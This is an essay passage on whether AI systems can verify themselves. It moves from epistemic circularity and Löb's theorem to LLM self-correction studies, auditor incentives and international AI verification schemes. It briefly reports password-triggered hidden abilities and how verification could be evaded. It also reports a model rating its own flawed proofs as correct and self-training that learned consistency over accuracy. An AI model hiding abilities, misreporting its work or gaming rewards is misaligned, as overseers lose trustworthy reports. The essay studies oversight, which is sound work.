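The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid ridiculed attempts to prove by reasoning that reasoning is reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts that he compared this to asking a man whether he is honest, since an honest man and a liar would both say yes. The agent did more than say yes, because it went through its descriptions one by one, but such a review can still rely on the same judgment it is meant to check.

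### A gauge checked against its own readings

In 2000 the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her fuel gauge shows but has no idea whether it is reliable. Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, sets out how she could try to find out:

1. She sees that the gauge reads "full".
2. She concludes that the tank is full.
3. She concludes that the gauge is right on this occasion.
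4. She does the same on many other days, with different readings, and the gauge gets a perfect record.
5. She concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Philosophers call it bootstrapping when a driver concludes that her fuel gauge is reliable by comparing its readings with beliefs about the tank that she took from the gauge itself. A broken gauge would earn the same perfect record. A dipstick in the tank would give her something separate to compare the readings with.

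Titelbaum argues that an investigation that can't count against a claim can't support it either. He imagines a king who has heard that a jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell true stories of his conquests if the rumour is right, or invent convincing ones if it is wrong. The king would hear convincing stories either way, so in Bayesian terms the likelihood ratio is 1, and he learns nothing about the rumour even if every story is true.

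The agent's review is somewhat better than this because it judged 1% of the descriptions false, but the customer would still need to know what a faulty agent would have reported.

Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, named the general problem. An argument that a source is reliable is epistemically circular if its premises come from that source. The conclusion doesn't appear among the premises, so the argument has no ordinary logical flaw. Alston thinks it can still justify a belief if people may trust a source without first showing that it is reliable. But he says it can't rationally convince someone who doubts the source, as the customer does, because that person will doubt the premises for the same reason.

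Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that theories of knowledge which let people trust a source before establishing its reliability make knowledge of that reliability too easy to get. Under such a theory, a driver could establish that her fuel gauge is reliable using only the gauge's own readings.

### Knights, knaves and fools

In *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, Barnett (2013) distinguishes bootstrapping from the more direct method of asking a source whether it is reliable, which he calls self-verification. In his example, Raymond visits an island where knights answer every yes-or-no question correctly, knaves answer incorrectly and fools answer at random. Raymond asks a stranger whether he is a knight and believes him when he says "yes", although a knave would also have said "yes".

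Suppose the three types are equally common. One "yes" raises the chance that the stranger is a knight from 33% to 40%, because half of the fools would have said "no". If Raymond asks ten times and hears "yes" every time, the stranger is almost certainly not a fool, and the chance that he is a knight rises to almost 50%. More questions can't raise it above 50%, because a knave always gives the same answer as a knight. Similarly, an AI system that checks its work repeatedly can expose errors it makes only sometimes, but not those it makes consistently.

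Barnett argues that self-reference isn't really the problem, since Raymond has no better reason to believe the stranger about the way to the harbour than about the stranger's own reliability. Similarly, replacing the agent's review with one by another AI system won't help the customer if she knows nothing about that system either.

A serious reply to the whole objection is that everyone relies on some source they can't check independently. If someone reports a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, Alston can look for himself or set up a camera, but then somebody has to look at the photograph. He thinks memory and reasoning probably can't be checked independently either. If people had to check every source before trusting it, they could never begin, because every check relies on a source too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that this puzzle, which goes back to the ancient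 sceptics, has no completely satisfactory solution.

The customer can't insist on an independent check of everything, because she has to trust her own eyes when she reads an auditor's report. But although nothing can replace her perception as a whole, she can use other evidence in place of the agent's opinion of itself, just as Roxanne could reasonably trust her senses and still have used a dipstick.

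### What a formal system can prove about itself

A developer might answer that its system proves its own soundness rather than just asserting it. Mathematicians in the 1920s similarly hoped for a system of axioms that could prove its own consistency, meaning that no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, can be derived from the axioms.

Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, shows that a consistent system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Most systems of interest meet these conditions.

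Martin Löb proved a more general result in 1955. If such a system proves the statement "if this system proves *P*, then *P*", then it also proves *P*. The system can therefore prove that its own proofs of *P* are reliable only if it can also prove *P*.

The proof uses a sentence *S* that refers to itself: "If the system proves *S*, then *P*." Gödel had shown how to write such sentences in arithmetic. The proof also assumes that the system proves "if the system proves *P*, then *P*".

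1. If the system proves *S*, it also proves that it proves *S*, because checking a proof is a routine calculation. From these two facts and the meaning of *S*, it proves *P*.
2. The system can carry out that reasoning itself, so it proves "if the system proves *S*, then the system proves *P*".
3. Together with the assumption, this gives a proof of "if the system proves *S*, then *P*".
4. But that sentence is *S*. The system therefore proves *S* and, by the first step, *P*.

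A system that endorsed all its own proofs would prove "if the system proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it would then prove 0 = 1, so no consistent system of this kind can endorse all its own proofs. Since 0 = 1 is false, the quoted statement is equivalent to "the system never proves 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. A consistent system of this kind therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

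An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including the statement of its own consistency. If a system strong enough for Gödel's theorem to apply proved its own consistency, that would show it was inconsistent.

Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to some weaker systems. Beginning in the 1990s, the logician Dan Willard constructed consistent theories that prove their own consistency. They can describe multiplication, but they can't prove that any two numbers have a product, and without that they can't construct sentences like *S*. But such a proof of consistency is no reason to believe the theory, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. The reason to believe that Willard's theories are consistent is his own argument, which uses ordinary mathematics from outside them.

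A language model isn't a system of axioms, and its answers aren't theorems, so none of this shows that a model can't usefully check its work. The results do apply to an agent that will replace itself only after proving that whatever its successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same axioms, Löb's theorem rules out that proof. The agent could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

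### Accurate, trusted and human-level

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, apply Gödel's and Turing's ideas to AI systems directly. They prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- *Accurate* means that the system never gives a wrong answer, although it may answer "don't know".
- *Trusted* means that some group of people assume that it is accurate.
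- *Human-level* means that whenever a person has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has at least some chance of solving it.

Take a system that reads programs and judges whether each one always stops. Panigrahy and Sharan use it to build a new program, which we can call *G*:

1. *G* receives a program *P* and a record that supposedly shows the system examining *P*.
2. If the record is genuine and ends in the verdict that *P* always stops, *G* runs *P* on this same input and returns a different result from the one *P* gives.
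3. Otherwise, *G* stops at once.

If the system is accurate, *G* always stops, because it runs *P* only after the system has correctly determined that *P* stops. But the system can never output the verdict that *G* always stops. If it did, someone could give *G* the genuine record of that verdict, with a copy of *G* as the program *P*. *G* would then have to return a different result from its own, which is impossible. People who assume that the system is accurate can therefore conclude that *G* always stops, but the system has to output "don't know".

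The mathematics is sound, but the result depends heavily on its definitions. The people in the theorem prove that *G* stops by assuming that the system is accurate, and someone who doubts this can't prove it either. People face similar limits. The sentence "The customer will never assert this sentence" is false if the customer asserts it. If she never does, it is true, and everyone except her can say so. That doesn't make the others better reasoners than she is, and Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing that human reasoning is superior.

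The definition of "human-level" is also strict, because a single failure disqualifies a system. A system that solved every problem in mathematics and engineering except those about programs built from its own code would not qualify, though Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that it could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

A similar theorem holds for imperfect systems, provided they always stop and their stated probabilities are within 0.25 of the true ones. In a version about running time, for any limit of *T* steps, there is a program with a short proof that it won't finish within the limit, but an accurate system needs almost *T* steps to reach that verdict. These examples also depend on programs that call the system they are meant to defeat.

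The theorem refutes a developer's claim that its verifier never errs and can settle every question about programs that people can settle, but it has no bearing on the weaker claim that the verifier is usually right about ordinary software. An outside verifier has the same limit. It might correctly approve *G*, but someone could build another program like *G* to defeat it.

### Where the right answers come from

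In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues asked a model a question, told it to look for problems in its answer, and then asked it to answer again. On grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of GPT-4, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89% after two.

Huang and colleagues found that some earlier papers reporting gains from self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. The correct answers were an outside signal, which a customer with a new question wouldn't have.

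In another test, several copies of GPT-3.5 debated their answers. Accuracy was 83% after two rounds, which took nine responses in all. A simple majority vote among nine separate answers reached 88.2%, so debate had no advantage over voting.

Those models are now several generations old, and developers have since trained models to check their work. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to do this in its January 2025 paper on the model DeepSeek-R1. During training, a program checked the model's final answers to mathematics problems against known answers, ran its code on test cases, and rewarded the model when it was right. The model learned to reconsider its steps without being taught to, because doing so led to more rewards. Training raised an early version's accuracy on a difficult mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%.

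When such a model answers a customer's question, it reconsiders its steps without outside help. It learned to do this well by training on thousands of problems for which somebody already had the answer, or at least a way to test one. The customer has good reason to expect the skill to carry over to similar problems, and less reason to expect it to carry over to very different ones.

Other systems get an outside signal while they work. Goedel-Prover-V2, a 2025 system, writes proofs in Lean. When Lean rejects a proof, the system reads the error messages and tries again, which raised its score on a standard set of problems from 88.1% to 90.4%. Its makers call this self-correction, but Lean determines whether the proof is correct. OpenAI's models also relied on Lean's checks in 2026 work, revising their proofs until Lean accepted them.

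DeepSeekMath-V2, from November 2025, comes closer to real self-verification. It writes proofs in ordinary language, which no kernel can check. DeepSeek trained it in stages:

1. Human experts graded a collection of proofs as wrong, partly right or right.
2. DeepSeek trained a verifier to find faults in a proof and predict the expert's grade.
3. The verifier could predict a low grade correctly while inventing the faults, so experts also graded its criticisms, and DeepSeek trained a second checker to detect invented ones.
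4. The model that writes proofs then earned rewards for proofs that the verifier liked and for assessing its own proofs honestly.
5. In the last two rounds of training, repeated runs of the verifier and the second checker replaced the human graders altogether.

The finished system scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, using a large amount of computing per problem. This is strong evidence that a trained model can judge arguments that no program can check mechanically. DeepSeek also reports that before the model was trained to assess itself honestly, it tended to call its own proofs correct even when the separate verifier could easily find the flaws.

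The outside signal here is the experts' grades, which enter at the beginning. Later rounds extend that signal to proofs no expert has seen. DeepSeek says the automatic grades agreed well with expert judgement when it checked them. A customer who relies on the system's assessment of its own proof is therefore relying on those experts and on that agreement holding for proofs like that one.

Training without any outside signal can work for a while. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Sheikh Shafayat and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model whenever its answer matched the majority of its own answers to the same question. At first it improved about as much as a model trained on correct answers. But with longer training it learned to give consistent answers whether or not they were right, and its accuracy collapsed. Agreement stopped being a good sign of accuracy once the model was rewarded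 for it. The reviewers who counted words in the peer-prediction example had exploited the same loophole.

### A checker with the same blind spots

The table uses invented figures to show how much a shared weakness matters when different checkers review a model's answers. The model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. The first checker passes 95% of the right answers. Any second checker also passes 95% of the right answers it receives, except the rerun, which repeats the first checker's verdicts.

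| Checking | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| A checker that shares the model's blind spots and catches 20% of errors | 855 | 80 | 8.6% |
| A checker that catches 70% of errors | 855 | 30 | 3.4% |
| The same 70% checker, run twice with identical verdicts | 855 | 30 | 3.4% |
| The 70% checker, then one that catches only 10% of what it missed | 812 | 27 | 3.2% |
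| The 70% checker, then an independent one that also catches 70% | 812 | 9 | 1.1% |

A second checker is very useful if its mistakes are independent of the first one's, but if the two mostly miss the same errors, the second does little except reject more correct answers.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that shared blind spots are common. Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* placed the same errors in a model's own earlier output or in a message from the user. The 14 models he tested were much better at correcting the user's errors. On average, they failed to fix about 64% of the errors in their own output that they should have been able to fix. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the difference between the two cases, so the models often had the knowledge they needed but didn't use it.

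Using a different company's model doesn't guarantee independence either. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test results, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing independently among three equally likely wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

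The customer can't tell from the verdicts alone which row of the table applies to her. The checker that catches 20% of wrong answers passes 93.5% of all answers, but so would a checker that catches 70% if the model were wrong only 2.3% of the time. About 0.7% of the passed answers would then be wrong, instead of 8.6%. To distinguish the two cases, somebody has to find out whether some of the answers are right.

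### Calibration without answers

*The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) offers a theorem about calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. If a model is well calibrated, 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. Wang claims that self-evaluation without labels (the correct answers) provides "exactly zero information about calibration".

The proof compares two situations in which a model gives every answer with 90% confidence. In the first, 90% of the answers are right, so the calibration error is 0. In the second, all of them are wrong, so the error is 0.9. The model produces the same text and confidence in both. A judge who sees only the questions, the answers and the model's internals must therefore give the same estimate of the error in both, and that estimate will be off by at least 0.45 in one of them. More computing power or a cleverer judge doesn't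 change this. Zhao's argument about the two email logs has the same structure.

Wang's own version gives a minimum error of 0.5, which is slightly too high, because for our model a judge who always guesses 0.45 is never off by more than 0.45. The error comes from relying on an impossible second situation, in which accuracy exceeds confidence by 1 and our model would have to be right 190% of the time. Replacing it with a situation where every answer is wrong repairs the argument.

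The theorem's assumptions matter more than this slip:

- *It is about the worst case.* The judge knows nothing that connects the model's confidence to its accuracy. If she knows that similar models are usually overconfident by ten points, she can make a better guess, but somebody needed labels to find that out.
- *The gap between confidence and accuracy changes gradually as confidence changes.* The example satisfies this condition, because the gap is the same throughout each situation.
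- *The truth can vary while the questions and answers stay the same.* This is reasonable for "Did the supplier receive the email?" but not for "What is 83 times 97?", which a capable judge can work out for herself.

The third assumption also fails when questions are logically connected. Suppose the judge asks the model each question in two wordings, and the model reports 90% confidence in every answer but contradicts itself on half of the questions. At least one answer in each contradictory pair must be wrong, so the model's accuracy is at most 75%. The judge therefore knows, without any labels, that the model's confidence is at least 15 percentage points too high. "Exactly zero information" is too strong in general, though it holds for questions about separate facts that the judge has no other way to determine.

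Wang also tested language models on standard benchmarks. On one large set of exam questions, three models were usually more accurate when they were more confident, with correlations from 0.55 to 0.95. A model's confidence can therefore help a customer decide which answers to check first. However, confidence poorly predicted the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, which Wang takes as support for the theorem. Some of these tests used very few data points. Several gave a correlation of −0.50 with a *p*-value of 0.67, which is what three points would give, and three points are too few to rule out a relationship.

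The customer can learn a lot from a modest number of labels. If she checks 100 of the answers the model gave with 90% confidence and finds 70 right, she knows it is overconfident by about 20 percentage points, give or take 9. The number of labels she needs grows as models improve, which is the "tax" in Wang's title. If a model is wrong only 1% of the time, a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing no errors.

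### An index that its subject helped to rate

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude leads. The figure rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, with people supervising the work. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to make the ratings.

That disclosure is useful because it tells readers which check is missing, but they can draw some conclusions without that check. If the rating model wrongly attributes to Claude a fixed share of the work that people led, that share can't have been much more than 1% in February, because the whole figure was below 1%. Such a constant bias therefore can't explain a rise to 26%.

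A change in bias could explain it. Anthropic might have used a different rating model by August, or the records might have changed. For example, if Claude now writes more of the records, they may include more about what Claude did.

An outsider could test the figure by rating 100 randomly chosen pieces of August's work. If the true share was 26%, the sample would usually give between 17% and 35%, which is precise enough to check whether the index is roughly right. The outsider would need access to Anthropic's internal work and a definition of "leads" clear enough for two people to apply the same way.

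### What self-checking is good for

Self-checking is good at finding inconsistencies. If the agent's log lists three emails on 12 September and its monthly summary mentions two, the agent can detect the mismatch but can't tell which record is wrong.

Self-checking works well on problems where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes a few seconds. Suppose each of a model's attempts at such a problem has a 10% chance of being right. After 50 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 99.5%, and an exact check will identify it. A customer can do the multiplication herself, so she doesn't have to trust the model's check.

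Many tasks include checks that a short program can do with the same result every time, such as whether a quoted sentence appears in the document the agent cites or whether an invoice number exists. Using a language model for these checks adds a source of error for no benefit. The model is more useful for questions that need interpretation, such as whether the quoted sentence supports the agent's conclusion.

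Self-checking is much less useful when an agent lacks the relevant facts. If it emailed a file to the wrong person because the address book was out of date, rereading the email will not reveal the mistake.

The customer can still use the agent's review to decide which descriptions to investigate first. In the table's example, 10% of the 1,000 answers are wrong. The 70% checker rejects 115 answers, of which 70 (61%) are wrong. Even the checker that shares the model's blind spots rejects 65 answers, of which 20 (31%) are wrong. The customer should ask the developer for the 1% of descriptions that the agent judged false and investigate them along with her random sample of 20.

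## Choosing and checking the outside verifier

The customer may not be able to investigate those 20 descriptions herself. Some concern other companies' emails, which the developer can't simply hand over, and others depend on technical details she doesn't understand. The developer offers to have an audit firm do the work. If she accepts the firm's report without repeating the check, the firm becomes her authority. A poorly chosen firm could leave her worse off than if there had been no audit, because she would probably stop asking questions.

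### Six questions about an auditor

She can ask six questions about the firm. Access comes first because the other answers hardly matter if the firm can't see the evidence.

1. *What can it see?* An auditor who reads only the developer's log can't find an incident that nobody logged. The firm needs records from elsewhere, such as the mail provider's list of deliveries, and it should draw the 20 descriptions itself.
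2. *Would it recognise a false description?* The customer can test this by slipping in five descriptions that she knows to be false. An auditor who catches 95% of false descriptions has a 77% chance of finding all five, while one who catches half has a 3% chance.
3. *Is it independent of the developer?* The developer might own part of the firm or supply its tools. If the firm reviews the descriptions with the AI model that the agent runs on, it will probably share the agent's blind spots.
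4. *Who chooses and pays it?* If the developer can replace the firm next year, the firm has a reason to be lenient even if nobody asks it to be.
5. *What happens if it is wrong?* The firm's contract may limit its liability to the size of its fee, or give the customer no right to sue at all.
6. *Could someone else repeat the check?* A report that gives the sample, the evidence and the rule for each verdict lets another auditor look for mistakes. A one-page letter of approval doesn't.

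Public claims by AI companies often fail the last test. Chaudhury's *From Claim to Check* examined 61 claims by 12 makers of AI models and found that only 21% could be verified directly from the information released with them. Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* graded 412 claims from model descriptions and evaluation reports. About 38% had good support, but only 26% of the safety claims did. The remaining claims in both studies may still be true, but an outsider would need more information to check them.

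A verifier's strength in one area can partly make up for weakness in another. If an auditor with a stake in the result publishes everything needed to repeat the check, a rival can expose any bias. But if the evidence must stay secret, the customer depends much more on the auditor's independence.

### Relying on people who know more

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argues that deferring to an expert can be more rational than thinking for oneself, though some philosophers had once regarded such trust as a poor substitute for knowledge. One of his examples is a physics paper with 99 authors, which reported how long a certain kind of particle survives. The work took many years of combined effort and several specialities, so no single author could have done it all or checked every part. If knowing the result required having all the evidence personally, nobody would know it.

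This supports the customer's decision to use an auditor, but she still needs a good reason to think that this auditor has good reasons. Alvin Goldman examined how a novice could get one in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). Suppose two auditors read the same log, and one finds no incidents while the other finds four. Goldman describes five kinds of evidence that the customer could use to choose between them:

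- the arguments each auditor gives, including replies to the other
- the views of other experts
- assessments of the auditors by people qualified to judge them, which include formal credentials
- signs of bias or a financial interest
- the auditors' track records.

She may be unable to judge whether an entry counts as an incident, but she can notice that the first auditor never discusses the four entries the second auditor listed. Goldman warns that such evidence can mislead, because someone with a weaker case may still be the better debater.

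The number of experts on each side can also mislead the customer. Suppose ten more auditors agree with the first, but all ten repeat whatever he concludes. They would agree whether he was right or wrong, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the customer should ignore it. Their agreement counts for more if they formed at least part of their judgement independently.

Track records are especially useful because a novice can often check a result without following the reasoning behind it. In Goldman's example, most people can't calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can watch the sky that day and see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Similarly, if an audit firm cleared five companies last year and incidents have since come to light at two of them, a customer needs no expertise to see a problem. However, a clean record means little if companies can usually keep incidents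 hidden.

### Who verifies the verifier?

If the customer hires an auditor because she doubts the developer, she could also doubt the auditor, and then whoever inspects the auditor. Financial auditing in the United States already has several such levels. Auditors check listed companies, the PCAOB inspects the auditors, and the SEC oversees the PCAOB. Adding another level doesn't solve the problem in principle, because somebody could doubt that one too.

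The customer can end the regress by doing some of the checking herself. Suppose the developer lets her see five of the 20 cases under a confidentiality agreement, and she picks them at random after the auditor has reported. If the auditor got six of the 20 wrong, she has an 87% chance of finding at least one of the mistakes. She can test the auditor this way without repeating the whole audit or relying on anyone else's opinion of the auditor's work.

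Using several verifiers can help, but auditors can share blind spots, just as AI checkers do. If each auditor misses 20% of incidents, and half of those misses come from a type of log that none of them can read, a hundred auditors would still miss at least 10% of incidents. After the first few, an auditor with different methods would help more than another of the same kind.

Liability gives the auditor a reason to be careful, but like the developer's deposit, it works only if a false report is likely enough to be discovered. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the scandal over its client Enron, so the consequences of failure can be severe for an auditor. Andersen had a lot to lose, including a reputation built over decades, but this didn't prevent the scandal.

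A track record can also end the regress, if someone other than the auditor found out what was true. None of these methods would satisfy a determined sceptic, who can always ask for one more check. The customer only needs the remaining risk to be small compared with what she could lose by trusting the agent.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Economists tested several of these safeguards together in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who measures their emissions. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 of these plants.

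In the original system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so a firm could win business by being known for leniency. The other rules looked strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

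The researchers and the regulator randomly assigned about half of the plants to a new system:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

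Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, often just below it. The problem was worse for some pollutants. According to *Unique study reduces pollution in India* (2013), 59% of plants broke the law on particulates, but standard audits identified only 7%.

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, to roughly 6%. Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them.

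Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully for plants in the new system, so a lack of skill can't explain their less truthful reports under the old one. This is strong evidence that the customer should ask who pays an auditor as well as how qualified it is.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the treated plants got all of them. Duflo and colleagues found some evidence, though not from random assignment, that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own. They also argue that the changes support one another. Rechecks do little if an auditor still needs a reputation for leniency to find work, and randomly assigning auditors does little if the fee is too low to cover the measurements. Auditors can report only on plants that let them in, and about 30% of the plants submitted no audit in the first year, which the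 new system didn't significantly change.

The colleges that did the rechecks could also have made mistakes, but random mistakes wouldn't explain why so many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The colleges had no obvious reason to lie, because they never audited plants of this type for a fee and so had no clients among them to please. Their results also fitted the rest of the evidence, so the chain of checking ended with them.

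Rechecking a fifth of the work can be enough to deter fraud. If the colleges choose each reading to remeasure independently, an auditor who invents ten readings has an 89% chance of having at least one remeasured. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the state later introduced key parts of the new system.

### A test that rejected correct answers

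The Gujarat auditors had a reason to mislead the regulator, but honest verifiers also make mistakes. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that AI companies have used to compare their models. A model receives a description of a fault in a real program and tries to fix it, and automatic tests check whether the fix works. The set is called "Verified" because experienced programmers reviewed problems from a larger set in 2024 and removed those that seemed unfair.

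OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. The audit covered 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 82 of them (59.4%) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited the problems most likely to have flawed tests. But the 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the full set, so even if all the others are sound, a model that solved everything correctly could score as low as 84%. The audit also found that some models had seen some of the problems during training, which could raise their scores. These errors don't simply cancel out, and they may change which model comes first.

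OpenAI had an interest in the result, since its own models were among those that failed the tests, but the problems and tests are public, so anyone can check the result by trying a correct solution on them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026. The earlier round of human screening had missed these faults, so a customer should ask when somebody last checked the verifier and what they found.

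### Rivals with no common authority

Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy any large AI model until it has passed certain safety tests. Neither would accept an auditor chosen by the other, and no court has authority over both. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union dealt with this problem by inspecting each other's weapons, so each acted as the other's outside verifier. But an inspector with full access to an AI model could steal it, and the model may be worth more than the agreement.

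Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the problem into four parts. The checking state has to confirm that:

1. the other side ran the computations it declared
2. those computations followed the rules
3. its declared data centres did no other large computations
4. it has no large hidden data centres.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the part where it is least likely to get caught. If the inspectors would detect 95% of violations in the first three parts but only 40% of hidden data centres, their chance of catching a careful cheat is 40%.

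Each side could therefore use several methods at once. Baker and colleagues describe six. Three are security features inside AI chips, devices that record network traffic, and sensors that measure a data centre's power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies. If three of these methods each had a 60% chance of detecting a violation, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 94%.

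Features inside the chips would give the clearest view of what the chips are doing, but they require trust in the chips' designers and manufacturers, and a state may not trust a rival's chip industry. Engineers also usually can't repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million advanced chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Separate monitoring devices may be easier to accept because the two states could agree on one simple design, scan the finished devices and take apart a random sample.

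The remaining problem is how to examine the secret models. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from an Oxford research group, propose a data centre in a neutral country that both states inspect and guard. In outline, the process works like this:

1. Equipment in the first state's own data centre makes cryptographic commitments to its code, models and data as it works. The second state receives the commitments but can't read what is behind them.
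2. The first state sends the actual files, encrypted, to the neutral data centre.
3. Computers there confirm that the files match the commitments, so the first state can't substitute a harmless model.
4. The second state's tests run on the files, and only the results leave the building.
5. The neutral data centre deletes the files.

The report gives two ways to make the commitments in the first step. One uses the "confidential computing" features of existing AI chips, which are meant to protect data even from the machine's operator. The other uses new network equipment that commits to all the traffic passing through it. The states could use both, so that a fault in the chips wouldn't defeat the whole scheme.

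Baker and colleagues have a similar idea for a small cluster of computers, in which each side controls the part of the setup that worries it most. The state doing the checking supplies and secures the computers, so it knows nobody has rigged the tests. The state under examination controls the surrounding room and everything that leaves it, including the operators, so it can stop them from carrying the model out. In the most secret cases, the result might be a single yes or no. Harack and colleagues suggest that a flag visible from far outside could even transmit it.

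Both sides would still have to accept several things that they couldn't fully check:

| Part of the scheme | What the state under examination must trust | What the state doing the checking must trust |
|---|---|---|
| The equipment | No hidden part copies its secrets | No hidden part falsifies the commitments |
| The neutral data centre | Nobody can get the models out | Nobody can change the tests or the results |
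| The host country | It won't seize the building while the models are there | It won't help the other side to interfere |
| The tests | They don't secretly search for military information | They would detect a violation if there was one |
| Places outside the scheme | Its rival has no hidden data centres when the roles are reversed | The other side has no hidden data centres |

The regress recurs in the row on tests. The checking state wants to keep its tests secret so that its rival can't prepare for them. But a secret test could expose a weakness, for example by showing whether a military model recognises a certain camouflage pattern. The state under examination therefore wants to test the tests, and the checking state may distrust that second set of tests in turn. Harack and colleagues suggest using neutral experts, comparing the results of tests written by several countries, and making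 the checking state commit to its test before it learns how others will examine the test. They don't claim that these measures solve the problem.

Tests can also miss a dangerous ability that the developer has hidden. A state might train its model to behave harmlessly unless it receives a password, and the researchers say it is unclear whether even skilled people with full access could detect this. The commitments would prove that the inspectors had the right model, but not that they had found all its abilities.

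Many parts of these schemes don't exist yet. Baker's group expects the technical methods to remain open to evasion until researchers solve a long list of problems. Its report is a working paper without formal peer review. Harack's group thinks states could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years of serious effort, but it is much less hopeful about verifying rules for AI in weapons. It also says a neutral data centre faces security problems with no publicly known robust solution.

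If such a scheme worked, the authority thesis would fail even for two hostile governments. The host country would provide the building, but each government would read the results and judge for itself whether the other had complied.

### Can technical verification mislead?

The state schemes and the proofs in earlier sections all turn a question about conduct into a question about a computation. *Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that verification often fails at this step. The paper examines cryptographic and statistical methods for checking AI companies' claims when outsiders have limited access. These methods share assumptions that simplify a complicated governance problem enough for a computer to handle it. The paper argues that these simplifications contain systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers and lead people to trust the process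 more than they should.

The certified model that failed on fresh data is an example of such a loophole. A technical check with a loophole can do more harm than no check, because a customer who would have been wary of a bare promise may stop worrying when she sees a certificate.

Researchers who design these methods had already accepted part of this criticism. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that a model might be dangerous even if inspectors confirmed that it used less than a certain amount of computing power. Choosing a rule that achieves its purpose is a separate problem, which their report leaves to others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for monitoring devices attached to AI chips, gives another example. A device might detect that an AI system is searching a program for security flaws, but it can't determine whether the operator wants to repair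 or exploit them.

The proposal suggests adding inspections, rewards for whistleblowers and intelligence work. It also concedes that these simpler methods might make the devices unnecessary if the states trust each other enough not to need very secure and private checks. Paris and colleagues want both technical and non-technical verification, so the two sides largely agree on the remedy.

They differ more over how much a warning helps. The designers state the limits of their methods in long technical reports, while a customer may see only a green tick and the word "verified". The danger of misplaced trust is therefore greatest when the person relying on a check doesn't understand it. An auditor can help by writing down what the check did not cover, in words the customer would use. Rejecting technical checks altogether would be a mistake, however, because without them the developer could swap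 the model or rewrite the log, and an inspector might never know.

### Audit laws and evaluators inside the laboratories

Governments and AI companies have begun to set up outside checks, and the six questions apply to these as well. Illinois has turned to an audit law, which can require an audit that a company would rather avoid. California has turned to a registry of AI auditors, which can help a customer find out who an auditor is and where to complain.

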